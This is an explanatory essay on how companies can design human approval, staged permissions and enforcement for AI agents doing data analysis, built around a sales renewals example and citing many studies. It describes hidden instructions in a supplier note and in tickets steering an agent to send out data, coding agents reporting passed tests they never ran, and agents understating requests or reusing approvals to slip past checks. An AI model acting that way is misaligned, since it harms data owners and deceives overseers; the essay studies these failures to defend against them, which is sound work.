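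These products change quickly, and Michael and Roesner could judge them only from the outside. The research proposals did better in some respects. More than half reduced the work for users, for example by accepting rules in plain language, and about as many enforced permissions predictably, mostly through ordinary software. None did both while also using formally defined rules, although Michael and Roesner think this is technically possible.

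The email draft is minor in itself, but it would be a problem for a business approver. A sales head who chose "Needs approval" would reasonably believe that the agent took no such action without their consent, and would take responsibility for the result on that basis. If software makes some of the decisions, the record has to show which ones, or nobody can tell what the sales head approved.

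## What an approval request should show

Once a company cuts the number of requests, its approvers can spend longer on each one, and the content of the request matters more. The one-sentence renewals request gives the sales head the task's purpose and recipients, but not whose records the agent will read, which records are off limits, or how long the approval lasts.

### Four versions of the same request

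Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much an approval screen's content changes people's decisions. They showed 80 volunteers, recruited through social media, 12 requests each from an agent that handled email, shared documents and purchasing. Half of the requests would have broken a restriction the user had set. In one case, the user wanted the agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". Instructions hidden in a supplier's note led the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asked to send to the auditor. The auditor was an approved recipient and the file had an ordinary name, so the request looked harmless.

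Each volunteer used one of four screens. The first showed a short description of the action, and the second added exact details such as the file and the recipient. The third also included the user's original restriction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth had the same facts as the log, but joined the relevant steps into a statement just above the buttons: the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and the agent would send it to the auditor.

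| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Restriction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The extra benefit of stating the consequence was about 8 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but this is uncertain, and the plausible range runs from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point decline. The study showed the restriction and the log on the same screen, so it cannot separate their effects.

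People who saw more information also refused more legitimate requests. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the sales head ought to refuse five requests in every hundred. Replacing the simplest screen with the fullest one would then have two effects:

5 × (0.550 − 0.242) ≈ 1.5 more bad requests refused

95 × (0.917 − 0.858) ≈ 5.6 more good requests refused

That is acceptable if a refusal only sends a question back to the requester, but a serious drawback if it ends the analysis. The figures would probably differ in practice, because half of the requests in the experiment were harmful and people look less carefully when harmful requests are rare.

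### Describing consequences instead of tools

More information helps only if the approver understands it. One way to help approvers understand a request is to replace tool names such as "hr_core.query" with descriptions of what will happen to data, money or people. The description "reads private messages" means the same to an approver whether the agent uses an email search or an export from a chat program.

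Participants in Yan's experiment saw descriptions like these, which Yan had prepared in advance, and still approved a good deal of overreach. For real tools, Yan's sorting software has to work from each tool's name, description and list of accepted inputs. A language model reads these and labels what the tool can do (such as read, delete or spend), what sensitive data it handles, and whether it affects anything beyond the user's own files and accounts. Sensitive data has its own label because a tool that opens a bank statement would otherwise be labeled only as reading.

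Three people labelled the same tools by hand for comparison. On 100 tools that Yan had not used to develop the instructions, the software matched the full human set of action labels for 69.0% and the main action for 90.0%. It agreed with the human label for data sensitivity on 77.8%. In a comparison on 120 tools, searching for words such as "delete" matched the full set of action labels for 43.3%, against 72.5% for the language model.

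Yan then simulated a user who had forbidden a category of action. The software failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11%, but the share of permitted tools that caused an interruption rose to 7%. Referral did not help more because the model was usually confident even when wrong.

Yan deliberately chose many difficult tools, so the error rate on ordinary ones may be lower. When the software labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, it gave five of them different action labels on different runs. An approver could therefore see different descriptions of the same tool at different times.

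A bigger problem for the renewals task is that the labels describe a tool in general, so they are no more specific than "database read" about which records the agent is requesting. Software also has to inspect the query to show the sales head that the agent is requesting the absence dates of ten account managers.

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a system that inspects individual requests. It works out what data a tool will use, how sensitive that data is, where the result will go and what the action will change. It then offers narrower and broader permissions, such as allowing searches in one file or in the whole folder. Sixteen users of AI agents compared it with ordinary "allow", "always allow" and "deny" buttons. They gave a lasting permission in 46% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13% with the ordinary buttons, but each lasting permission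 in ConLeash had a limit. Fifteen of the 16 preferred ConLeash. People evidently use narrower options when they have them, though these results do not show that they refused excessive requests more often.

A plain description can also be too reassuring. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 98% of practitioners were more willing to grant read-only permissions than other kinds. That preference makes sense in programming and some kinds of data analysis. *From Overload to Insights* (2026), a study of an agent that helps scientists analyse complex data, concluded that approval requests should concentrate on editing and running code and leave out reading. But most of the sensitive steps in the renewals task are reads. The description "read-only access to the personnel system" would be accurate but would hide the main reason to refuse.

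### Eight fields and the evidence for them

No study has tested a complete request form for open-ended business analysis. The fields below combine published advice, parts of screens that researchers have tested, and reasoning from how such analyses develop.

| Field | What the approver can ask | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Business question and the decision it serves | Is the answer worth this much access? | Evidence for stating the purpose; reasoning for the decision |
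| Whose data, and how many people | Who might object or come to harm? | Published advice and reasoning |
| Sources included and excluded | Does the question need all of this? | Tested as part of whole screens |
| Combinations that raise sensitivity | What could someone learn by joining these sources? | Weak evidence; mostly reasoning |
| What leaves the system, and who receives it | Should these people know this? | Tested as part of whole screens |
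| What can be undone | What happens if this is a mistake? | Survey evidence for changes to data; reasoning for disclosures |
| Expiry | How long does this approval last? | Reasoning |
| Discoveries that require a new decision | What does this approval not cover? | Reasoning |

The request should state the purpose because people judge the same data differently in different settings. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which draws on the survey by Wu and colleagues, notes that participants would share a type of data, such as their location, for one purpose but not for another. If the request also states the decision that the answer will serve, the approver can ask whether a source could change that decision. If the sales directors are choosing between lower prices and more support staff, customers' complaints could change their minds, but an employee's absence in February probably could not.

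*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that permissions should name the people affected as well as the resource. For example, access to a shared calendar does not give an agent the authority to cancel someone else's meeting. In the renewals task, the sales head learns less from "personnel system" than from "ten account managers in your region". The number of people matters too, and a smaller number is not always safer. A leak about thousands of customers harms more people, but individuals are easier to identify in a finding about ten employees.

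The best evidence for including the list of sources is that Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved fewer harmful requests when they saw exact details. The request should also show excluded sources, because it is hard to notice that an agent has broken a restriction without knowing what the restriction is. The same was true of a monitor that Hossain and colleagues built to detect violations by comparing the agent's actions with the user's restriction. It caught 69 of 80 violations that only became apparent over several steps. Without the restriction, it caught 30 and raised three times as many false alarms.

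Exclusions must be specific for software to enforce them. In a study by Li and colleagues, participants wrote 48 rules in their own words, and ConLeash could apply 45 of them. The other three were too vague, such as "don't touch my photos". No list can cover everything an agent might open, so it is probably most useful to exclude sensitive sources related to the question, such as call transcripts and performance reviews.

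Combinations are harder to describe. Hossain and colleagues' experiment came closest to testing this, with a consequence statement that connected the attachment with the raw invoices behind it. That statement described steps the agent had already taken, but a request made before the work begins has to predict them. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers also approved the same number with the statement as with the log, 7 of 30 in each case. The field is still worth including because a manager is unlikely to foresee these combinations alone, but someone who knows the data has to write it.

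Recipients are easier to judge, because a manager usually knows who should see what. The request should show which content each recipient would get. ConLeash does this by offering permission to send specific files to specific people, so approval to email a customer a brochure does not cover sending a price list.

An approval request should show whether the agent's disclosures can be undone, as well as its changes to data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a coloured signal, from green for easily reversed actions to red for irreversible ones. Reading absence records changes nothing in the database, so it would presumably get a green signal. But if the agent puts what it learned into a summary for the directors, that disclosure cannot be undone once they have read it.

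An expiry date is easy to understand but often hard to set. ConLeash cannot express a limit such as "allow for today". Michael and Roesner found that old sessions in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, kept their access to a folder when the user reopened them, and the researchers found no way to revoke that access within the app. Only six of the 21 research proposals they surveyed clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

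The last field exists because nobody can list the steps of an open-ended analysis beforehand. IMDA recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. For an analysis, the checkpoints should also include a new source, a new group of people or a new recipient. The sales head can understand these checkpoints without knowing which ones the agent will reach.

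### The renewals request, rewritten

The original request was a single sentence:

"Find out why customer renewals fell in the north-east last quarter, and send the sales directors a summary."

Suppose the requester has heard that an account manager was away for part of the quarter and wants the agent to check whether absences contributed. The fuller request might look like this, with all numbers invented.

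| Part of the request | Text |
|---|---|
| Headline | Explain the fall in north-east renewals, using customer records and employee absence records |
| Question and decision | Why did fewer customers renew last quarter? The sales directors will use the answer to choose between lower prices and more support staff. |
| People | 750 business customers: 400 whose contracts ended last quarter and 350 from the quarter before, for comparison (counted). About 1,200 named contacts at those customers (estimated). Ten account managers (counted). |
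| Sources requested | Contracts and payment records for the 750 customers. Their support tickets, about 2,300, including the text customers wrote. The dates on which the ten account managers were absent last quarter, without reasons. |
| Sources excluded | Call transcripts, pay, performance reviews, staff messages, customers in other regions, and the web. |
| Combinations | Matching absences with lost customers would show how each manager's accounts fared while that manager was away. With only ten managers, colleagues could work out who is meant. |
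| Output and recipients | One summary, by email, to the four sales directors. It will not name customers or employees. |
| What can be undone | The agent will not change any records. Nobody can take back the summary once a director has read it. |
| Expiry | Friday at 6 p.m., or when the agent sends the summary, if that is earlier. |
| New decision needed | If the agent wants another source, further information about individual employees, another recipient, or data on more than 800 customers. |
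| If you refuse a source | Without support tickets, the agent can compare prices and contract terms but not complaints. Without absence records, the summary will state that it did not examine staffing. |
| Your choices | Approve, narrow or refuse each source separately, or send a question to the requester. |

*When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends that approval prompts show the exact effect of an action and the alternatives that remain. The line about refusing a source follows that recommendation. Without this line, a manager might approve the use of the absence records for fear that refusing would stop the whole analysis.

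### How the decision changes

With the one-sentence request, the sales head can only accept or reject the whole analysis, and will probably accept it because the question is worth answering. The fuller request lets the sales head approve the use of contracts, payment records and support tickets but refuse the absence records.

Simple arithmetic supports that refusal. If the 400 contracts were spread evenly, each manager had 40 to renew in a 13-week quarter, or about three a week. A two-week absence would overlap with around six. Even if those customers left more often than usual, six contracts would be too few to show that the absence was the cause, but the comparison would still draw the directors' attention to one employee. A much longer absence would provide stronger evidence, though the sales head would probably know about it already.

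In the run described earlier, two managers handled more than half of the lost accounts. If the agent is refused permission to examine staffing, it might attribute the losses to prices instead. The sales head can reduce this risk by checking privately whether someone covered the absent managers' accounts, then telling the directors only whether cover was a problem.

The wording of the refusal also matters. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems let users distinguish between denying one action and ruling out a whole approach. If the sales head refuses only "absence records", the agent might look for the same information in shared calendars or automatic email replies. "Do not try to find out who was absent" rules out those sources too, because it states the outcome the sales head wants to avoid.

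The fuller request does not show where the analysis will lead. If the support tickets again contained too little information, the agent would have to stop and ask before opening call transcripts. The sales head would then know why the agent needed the transcripts and could weigh that reason against what customers and staff might have said in them.

### Who writes the summary

Research on coding agents gives reasons for caution about letting an agent describe its own task, even though it already has the instructions and can write clearly. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents, and compared what the agents wrote with automatic logs of what they did. The agents' final reports mentioned only about one action in eleven.

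Agents' reports had to omit many actions, because the typical session contained 59 actions and the typical report made four claims. Approvers also need short summaries. More seriously, some claims had no support in the log. For example, one agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had not run any.

Inaccurate reports also appear outside that collection. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate reports made up 23% of the misalignment episodes that researchers identified. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) suggests that training may be partly responsible, because it may reward responses that sound complete, while honest reporting is harder to measure.

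These studies concern reports written after the work, and an agent might describe a task more accurately before it starts. But even an accurate description can go out of date. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents abandoned 28% of their planned steps on average. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its final report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work it had done. An approver who compared the report with the plan could wrongly conclude that the agent had followed it.

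The requester is a better source for the purpose, the decision and the recipients. They know why the question came up, and the sales head can hold them responsible for the answer. But they may know no more about the company's tables than the sales head does. They also want approval, so they have a reason to make the task sound as narrow and harmless as they can.

System metadata, the information a company's software holds about its own data, is the best source for anything that can be counted or looked up. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes business software that prepares a preview before an agent changes data. The software assigns a higher risk level if the action affects more than ten records, crosses from one brand to another, or cannot be undone, and it can hold the action until someone approves it. Because the system produces the preview, the agent cannot leave out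 an inconvenient fact.

But metadata does not show what the facts mean to people. If a company applied Pan and Hou's rule about the number of records to reading data as well as changing it, reading 750 contracts would raise the risk level, but reading ten people's absence records would not. The count is useful only with a description of whose records they are.

Separate software, such as another language model, can turn table names and filters into plain sentences and may flag a combination that the requester missed. Yan's results show that it will also make mistakes. Hossain and colleagues' monitor uses a trusted record of the agent's actions, including where the contents of each file came from, and never uses the agent's own account. In a test, it detected 107 of 120 violations, but when part of the record was missing, it detected only 51 of the 80 that developed over several steps. Some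 of the other 29 would have reached an approver without a warning, although the monitor is designed to report missing evidence when it detects a gap.

A wrong summary may be worse than none if it leads the approver to stop checking. The volunteers in the experiment saw only correct consequence statements, and Hossain and colleagues want a further study of whether people catch false ones. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a screen with a short summary of an agent's work and a list of its requirements and assumptions. Hossain and colleagues report that the screen helped people find errors faster but also increased their false confidence.

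An approval request should probably have several authors. The requester would write the question, the decision and the recipients, and the system would supply the sources, counts and dates. A separate language model could put technical details into plain words, and someone who knows the data would check the combinations of data. The request would label anything the agent wrote and link each factual line to its origin. No study has directly compared these authors, so this division of work is based on the information available to each.

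### Keeping the request short enough to read

The rewritten request takes more than a minute to read, while the original sentence takes a few seconds. A minute is reasonable for an analysis that may open personnel records, but too long for sending one renewal total to the finance director. For a closed task like that, the request needs only a line or two naming the figure and the recipient.

Even when people read extra information, it slows them down and adds to their workload. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took about twice as long with the two most detailed screens as with the simplest one, and rated the workload at 43 or 44 out of 100 instead of 27. Each volunteer made only 12 decisions, and a manager with dozens of requests would be more tempted to skip parts of them.

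Official advice addresses the problem but gives little detail. Conventus Law's *Singapore's Framework for Agentic AI Systems* summarises IMDA's guidance as keeping approval requests "contextual and digestible". The habits of software practitioners are a better guide to what to put first. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a third said they skimmed permission requests, and a quarter said they concentrated on the command or title. The rewritten request therefore mentions employee absence records in its headline, even though they are a small part of the analysis. With a headline such as "Renewals analysis, north-east", only approvers who read as far as the fourth row would see the most sensitive source.

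An exact figure suggests that someone has checked it. The system can count 750 customers from their contracts, but it may only be able to guess how many people appear in their support tickets. If it displayed "1,187 contacts", the sales head might mistake the guess for a count. The system should round the figure and label it as an estimate. Where there is no basis for an estimate, as with the number of people mentioned in call transcripts, the system should list the number as unknown.

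People tend to copy text into fields that rarely change. After a few weeks, every request from the sales department might have "to support business decisions" as its purpose and "none" under combinations. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people more readily accepted consent notices that looked like familiar boilerplate. Software could show standard details, such as the usual Friday expiry, in smaller type and put anything that differs from the team's previous request at the top. A fifth recipient would then stand out even to a sales head who had approved the other four many times.

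## Approving in stages and holding the agent to what was approved

Even the fuller renewals request covers only what someone can foresee before the agent starts. To allow for the rest, a company can approve a wide range of sources at the start, or approve a small first piece of work and require the agent to ask for approval before doing more.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls the first option front-loaded authorization and describes it as weaker than an ordinary OAuth consent, because nobody yet knows which tool calls the agent will make. A wide approval also makes the sales head judge the most sensitive sources when there is least reason to use them, since the need for call transcripts is only a guess before anyone has read the tickets. If the sales head approves everything, the agent can read personnel records throughout the run, even if it ends with a finding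 about prices.

### The renewals task in stages

A staged procedure could work like this:

1. The agent reads only the names and descriptions of tables.
2. It proposes sources for a first analysis, and the sales head receives a request in the form shown earlier.
3. The sales head approves, narrows or refuses each source, and the agent works within those limits.
4. If the agent needs a new source, group of people or recipient, it stops, reports what it has found and asks.
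5. Someone checks the result before the recipients get it.

The data team can allow the first step for every task, so the sales head doesn't have to approve it. The catalogue must leave out sample rows, which agents tend to read when they look for data. It should also leave out tables whose names reveal confidential information, such as "redundancies_2027".

In the renewals task, the sales head's first decision is the same as before, letting the agent use the contracts, payment records and tickets of 750 customers but not the absence records. As in the earlier run, prices and contract lengths do not explain the fall in renewals, and the tickets contain too little to show why 84 of the 400 customers whose contracts ended last quarter left.

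The agent now asks for call transcripts, with a better reason than it could have given at the start. The sales head agrees to transcripts for the 84 lost customers, with staff names removed. In the transcripts, several customers complain that their account manager stopped returning calls, so the agent asks to match customers with managers and look up the managers' absences. The sales head refuses and checks privately whether anyone covered for absent managers.

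Other customers mention a rival's offer, and the agent asks to search the web. By this point it has read text from outsiders, which could contain hidden instructions to send data out through a search. *Authorization Architectures* recommends that an agent lose the right to write or send after reading untrusted content, until someone authorises it again. A sales head would probably not think of this danger, so it has to appear in the request. The sales head refuses the search and instead supplies the rival's price list, which the sales team already has.

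The fifth decision is whether to release the summary to the four directors. The table compares this run with the alternatives, assuming that the agent runs 60 queries and sends one email, and that the sales head spends four minutes on each large decision and 30 seconds on each small one.

| | One broad approval | Staged approval | Approval of every query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions by the sales head | 1 | 5 | 61 |
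| Time spent deciding | 4 minutes | 20 minutes | About 30 minutes |
| Chance to refuse the absence records | Only if the first request mentions them | When the agent asks for them | When the query appears, if the sales head recognises it |
| Check on the summary | None | A separate decision | The last of 61 prompts |

The number of stages depends on what the agent finds. If prices had explained the fall, the sales head would have made only two decisions, one about the first analysis and one about the summary. None of the experiments described here compared the three arrangements on a data analysis, so the case for staging rests on reasoning. The main advantage of staging is that the sales head can recognise what each decision is about and has evidence for or against it when making it.

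Existing software supports parts of the fourth step. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, gained a "step-up" procedure in its July 2026 revision. An agent can start with narrow access, and when an operation needs more, the server reports that the credential is insufficient and the agent can request a wider one. *AC4A* (2026) describes an access-control system that shows the user which permission is still missing after a refusal. This only tells the user how to make the action succeed. An approver also needs to see what will happen if the permission is withheld.

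### Turning a yes into a limit

The sales head's decisions protect people only if the company's systems block everything the sales head hasn't approved. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends keeping boundaries in place when an agent changes its plan, which happens constantly in open-ended analysis.

One way to do this is to give the agent two credentials. The first proves the agent's identity but gives no access to data. After the sales head approves a stage, a server issues the second, which specifies the task and its limits. *Authorization Architectures* calls this just-in-time provisioning and contrasts it with broad credentials that an agent holds whether or not it needs them.

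The agent's role in the company limits what an approval can grant. If agents in the sales department may never read pay records, the sales head's approval should not change that. But roles are too coarse to be the only limit. The review gives the example of a "support assistant" role, which bundles permissions that should vary with the customer, the ticket and the sensitivity of the data. The agent should therefore get only the access that its role, the requester's own rights and the approval all allow.

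Within that boundary, the database can give the agent a view, which is a saved query that behaves like a table. The view could contain only the 750 approved customers' tickets and omit the columns for telephone numbers and email addresses. The agent can query the view freely but cannot access the underlying table.

| What the sales head approved | What enforces it | How well it works |
|---|---|---|
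| Contracts and payments of 750 customers | A view containing only those customers | Well |
| Tickets without contact details | A view without those columns | Fairly well, though customers also type telephone numbers into their messages |
| At most 800 customers | A running count across all of the task's queries | Well, if the system counts customers and not rows |
| A summary for four directors | A mail server that accepts only four addresses from this agent | Well, until a director forwards the email |
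| Access until Friday at 6 p.m., or until the agent sends the summary | A credential that expires, and that the system cancels on sending | Well for new queries |
| No attempt to find out who was absent | No access to personnel records or calendars, and a check on the summary | Partly |
| Use only for the choice between lower prices and more support staff | Nothing directly | Poorly |

If a row limit applies to each query separately, ten queries can read ten times as much as the sales head approved. The limit also restricts only volume. In the earlier example of two pay totals, each query returned a single row, and together they revealed one person's salary.

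A time limit on a credential is not enough either, because the credential can outlast the task. *Authorization Architectures* proposes a test in which a user lets an agent query a database for an hour but withdraws permission after 45 minutes. A query at minute 50 should fail, and the system also has to handle any query still running when permission is withdrawn. In *AC4A*, removing one permission may not end the access, because an overlapping permission may still cover it, and the user has to keep track of the overlaps.

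Finally, the systems must compare what the agent does with what the person approved. Lecture slides from UT Austin illustrate this with software that publishes students' grades. The software checks that the request is complete, that the students and course exist, that this agent may publish grades, and that a person accepted this exact version. For the last check, it computes a digest, a short code that changes whenever the content does. If someone alters a score after approval, the digest no longer matches and the software stops.

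Hong tested a similar check on the delivery of a report. When the delivery address changed after approval, neither Hong's system nor a comparison application sent anything, and a component of Hong's system asked for approval again within the same task. Hong ran each condition once per system, with simulated services, so the tests show that the check can work but give little evidence of how often it would fail.

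*Janus* (2026), which describes a system for keeping verifiable records of agents' actions, warns that an approval must attach to the proposal a person saw, not to the agent's attempt at a step. Otherwise the agent could retry the step with a different proposal and reuse the earlier approval. Its developers found this fault in a system whose audit had confirmed every decision. The audit missed the fault because it checked each decision in isolation.

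Even a correct match with what was approved is reliable only if the agent accurately describes what it is doing. In tests with loan applications and a simulated approver who accepted everything, a fixed rule in *Janus* refused every loan the agent declared to be above its limit, 20 in one setting and 21 in another. But it allowed four loans in the first setting and three in the second to be paid because the agent's declaration understated the request.

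An exact match works for the renewals summary, because the text and the four recipients exist when the sales head approves them. The agent has not written the queries by then, so the system can only check that each query stays within the approved limits. That check is safest in the database, because every query goes through it. The agent's own software has more information about the task, but a query that takes another route can bypass it. The database receives only a credential with each query, so the credential has to carry the limits.

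### What the limits miss

Purpose is one of two parts of scope that are hard to turn into technical limits. A database can check that a query reads approved contracts, but the same query could support a decision about prices or a plan to dismiss the least successful account manager. The sales head's only practical means of preventing the second use are a rule that people have to follow and a record of who received the result.

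The second is inference. Suppose the ticket view includes the names of the staff who replied. The agent could notice that one manager's name disappears for two weeks in February and conclude that the manager was away, without opening an absence record. Every query would be within the limits. Removing staff names from the view would prevent this particular inference, but someone would have to anticipate it.

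Current technology offers little help with the general problem. *Authorization Architectures* rates ten families of security mechanism against seven requirements. Limiting what an agent can infer by combining sources is the only requirement that no family meets more than partially in the research it reviewed. The nearest approach, labels that follow data from one tool to the next, can show that a summary draws on call transcripts but not what it reveals about the people in them. Labels would still help in the renewals task, because the system could hold back any text with a transcript label until a person has read it.

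### Avoiding some of the decisions

Staging becomes easier if the agent can often do without restricted data. In 2025 Meta described two agents that handle access to its data warehouse, one for the employee who wants data and one for the team that owns it. When an employee runs into a restricted table, the first agent suggests alternatives, such as a less restricted table, a version of the query without the restricted columns, or an existing analysis. Employees used to depend on colleagues to learn about such alternatives. In the renewals task, a monthly count of complaints by cause might make the transcripts unnecessary, and the sales head would have one fewer decision to make.

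Meta also lets employees see a small amount of restricted data while they are still exploring. The employee's agent infers their purpose from their profile and recent work. The owner's agent examines the query, the table descriptions and the owner's written rules, and a language model proposes a decision with reasons. The system then checks that decision against fixed risk rules. It also considers the form of the query, such as whether it returns totals or a random sample, and gives each employee a daily data budget based on how much they usually access.

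The budget and the fixed rules are the strongest parts of this design because they still work if the language model makes a mistake. The inferred purpose is weaker. Meta's example is an employee woken at midnight by a failed data pipeline, whose next requests probably concern the repair. By the same reasoning, absence records would look relevant for anyone working on renewals. A small preview is also safer for some tables than others, since five rows from a table of ten account managers cover half the team.

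Meta's post gives no accuracy figures. The company tests the system every day on past requests, which should reveal when an update makes it worse. But if the expected answers come from earlier human decisions, the system can score well by repeating old mistakes. People still oversee requests for full access, although Meta expects its agents to become more autonomous. Meta also lists agents that act on an employee's behalf as an unsolved problem. Such an agent could, within minutes, use up a budget sized for a human.

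When the agent does need restricted data, software can at least draft the scope. *Authorization Architectures* describes interactive refinement, in which the system proposes a scope in plain language and a person approves, narrows or rejects it. Without that step, the model requesting access may also write the rules for its own access, and a manipulated prompt could widen them. *AC4A* takes a similar approach. A user can ask in plain words for the agent to see July's calendar entries, and the software drafts a permission for the user to edit. This gives the approver more to read, and the errors in predicted permissions described earlier suggest that the drafts will need checking.

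The review's other suggestion is a template, a scope that the company approves in advance for a common type of task. A template for quarterly renewals might cover one region's contracts and payment records and allow a summary for that region's directors. The agent could then begin without new approval and ask only about the tickets. Templates are easy to verify but inflexible, and they go out of date. If someone adds a column of customers' health notes to the payments table, the template should not include it automatically.

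### From one decision to a general rule

A company could also build its rules from its approvers' decisions. After the sales head allows an agent to read the call transcripts of 84 lost customers, software might offer to allow transcripts for all future renewals tasks. But if next quarter's lost customers include one that is suing the company, the rule would let an agent read that customer's transcripts too.

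Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) used *Janus*, a test bed unrelated to the record-keeping system of the same name, to examine six software assistants that involve users in permission decisions in different ways. One turns a single decision into a broader rule. According to Yan, the tests showed that a rule that suits one case may not fit a later one. Brigham and colleagues found that user input could make agents considerably safer, but that none of the six designs worked best in all situations. They used three kinds of simulated user, so the results do not show how often a real manager would accept a bad rule.

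Managers would probably accept many of these rules. Before Li and colleagues' study of narrower permissions, 13 of the 16 participants said they used "always allow" simply to get rid of prompts. Rules made this way reflect impatience more than judgement. Two of the systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed store users' decisions and use ordinary software to apply them to later requests. This makes the result predictable, but careless decisions are applied as reliably as careful ones.

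Yan suggests that the software propose narrower rules and ask the user to confirm them. If someone repeatedly approves messages to one recipient, the software could allow messages to that recipient and keep asking about new ones. For the renewals task, a rule that allows sending summaries to the four directors seems safe enough. A lasting rule doesn't suit transcripts, because their content changes with every call.

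### Judging effects instead of descriptions

With all of these methods, the approver judges an action before it happens. Another approach is to carry out the action in a closed copy of the system and let the approver judge what it did. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that does this for coding agents. Caper saves the state of the agent's workspace, runs the proposed command with the network switched off, and holds back the output from the agent. It then summarises the effects, such as changed files and attempted connections, for a language model that compares them with the user's task. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent sees the output. If not, Caper restores the saved state and tells the agent why.

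In one test, the agent ran a command called "make migrate" to update a database, as the user had asked. The command also deleted three tables, which was not clear from its name. Caper's summary showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the model blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the update.

The researchers built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command did damage, and paired each with a twin in which the same command was safe. They tried the same approving model with different information:

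| Information besides the conversation and the command | Tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Effects predicted by the model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Effects observed by running the command | 7.8% | 1.0% |

When given predictions instead of observations, the model prevented at least as much harm but also refused most of the safe commands. An approver who can only imagine what an action will do must either trust it or refuse a lot of useful work. The sales head is in this position when asked about a source the agent has not opened yet.

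The approver in these tests was a language model and the actions were computer commands, so the percentages do not apply to managers approving data analysis. The tests also included no attacker who knew about Caper and tried to evade it. The two-step idea could still work for analysis. Software could run a query, withhold the answer, and report that the answer covers ten employees and would show one person's absences. This description must not contain the answer itself, or the sales head learns what the approval is meant to protect. Caper takes the same precaution with passwords, reporting what kind of secret a command exposed but never the secret itself.

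Rollback is useful when an agent changes data. If the renewals agent deletes contracts that it mistakes for duplicates, the company can restore them with little harm done, provided someone notices in time. But once a director has learned of a colleague's absence, the company can't undo the disclosure. Wu, Chen and colleagues also tested a system that let commands run and left the agent to undo harmful changes afterwards. In a broader set of 682 tasks, 21.2% still ended in harm, about the same as the 19.7% with no approval. One reason was that the agent could not take back a password once a command had sent it out.

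Disclosure to the agent is also hard to reverse. Suppose the sales head lets the agent read the transcripts and withdraws permission an hour later. The database will block new queries, but the agent's working notes already contain what customers said. To remove it, the system would have to discard those notes and restart the agent from a copy saved before it opened the transcripts. Withholding a result from the agent until someone has approved it avoids the problem.

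### Checking what leaves

National statistics offices have long faced a similar problem. They let outside researchers analyse confidential records in secure centres, where researchers can run any analysis within an approved project but cannot take anything out themselves. Trained staff check each table or graph before it leaves. The staff look for figures based on too few people, often fewer than ten, totals that a single company dominates, and results that would identify someone when combined with an earlier release.

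Such a check would stop the sentence saying that renewals halved among customers whose account manager was away in February, because only one manager was away then. It would probably pass the statement that 31 of the 84 lost customers complained about unreturned calls. But prose is harder to check than a table. The phrase "our longest-serving account manager" contains no number, yet everyone in the office would know who it refers to. The sales head would notice that at once, while a data specialist would be more likely to notice that two totals differ by one employee. The renewals summary is short enough for both to read.

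The research centres also offer an alternative to staging. The company could let the agent read widely in a closed environment, without web access or email. The company would put most of its effort into checking the summary. The sales head would make two decisions instead of five, and the agent would not have to stop partway through.

This works best for sources whose details are sensitive but whose totals are not, such as call transcripts. It works less well for the records of ten known employees, because almost any finding would be about a particular person. Employees may also object to the analysis itself, whatever the summary leaves out. The environment is closed only if the language model runs inside it or on servers that the company trusts with the data. Research centres also rely on researchers who are trained and face penalties for misuse. Those safeguards don't apply to an agent,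 which could still put customer data into the summary if it reads hidden instructions in a ticket, so the check at the end has to be thorough.

### What staging costs

The staged renewals run stops four more times than a run with one broad approval. If the sales head takes two hours to answer each request, that adds a working day to an analysis the agent might otherwise finish in a morning. The agent can save some of this time by asking about staff records and the web together, since both questions arise from the same transcripts. It can also continue with approved work while it waits.

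Eight analyses a day with five decisions each would also bring back the forty daily requests that made careful review unrealistic. *Authorization Architectures* warns that asking for permission too often leads to fatigue and to broad "remember my approval" grants, which would undo the benefit of staging. A company should therefore reserve the full procedure for open-ended work with sensitive data, and let closed tasks, such as sending one renewal total, run on a template.

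Approving in stages may also make later requests harder to refuse. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a large request after accepting a small one the foot-in-the-door effect. By the time the agent asks for absence records, the sales head has already approved two stages, the directors are expecting an answer, and the agent can present the records as what the analysis still lacks. None of the studies described here measured how strongly this effect influences approvals of agents' work. But each later stage resembles the "ask me first" rules in Yan's experiment, under which participants approved two thirds of the overreaching requests they received.

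The sales head can resist some of this pressure by settling the firmest limits in advance. If pay and performance reviews are off limits from the start, the agent won't need to ask about them later. It also helps if the agent writes up its findings each time it stops. After reading the transcripts, it can report that prices did not explain the fall and that many lost customers complained about unreturned calls. The directors could use those findings to choose between lower prices and more support staff, even if the sales head refused access to the absence records.

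## Who should approve, what the rules require, and how to test the approvers

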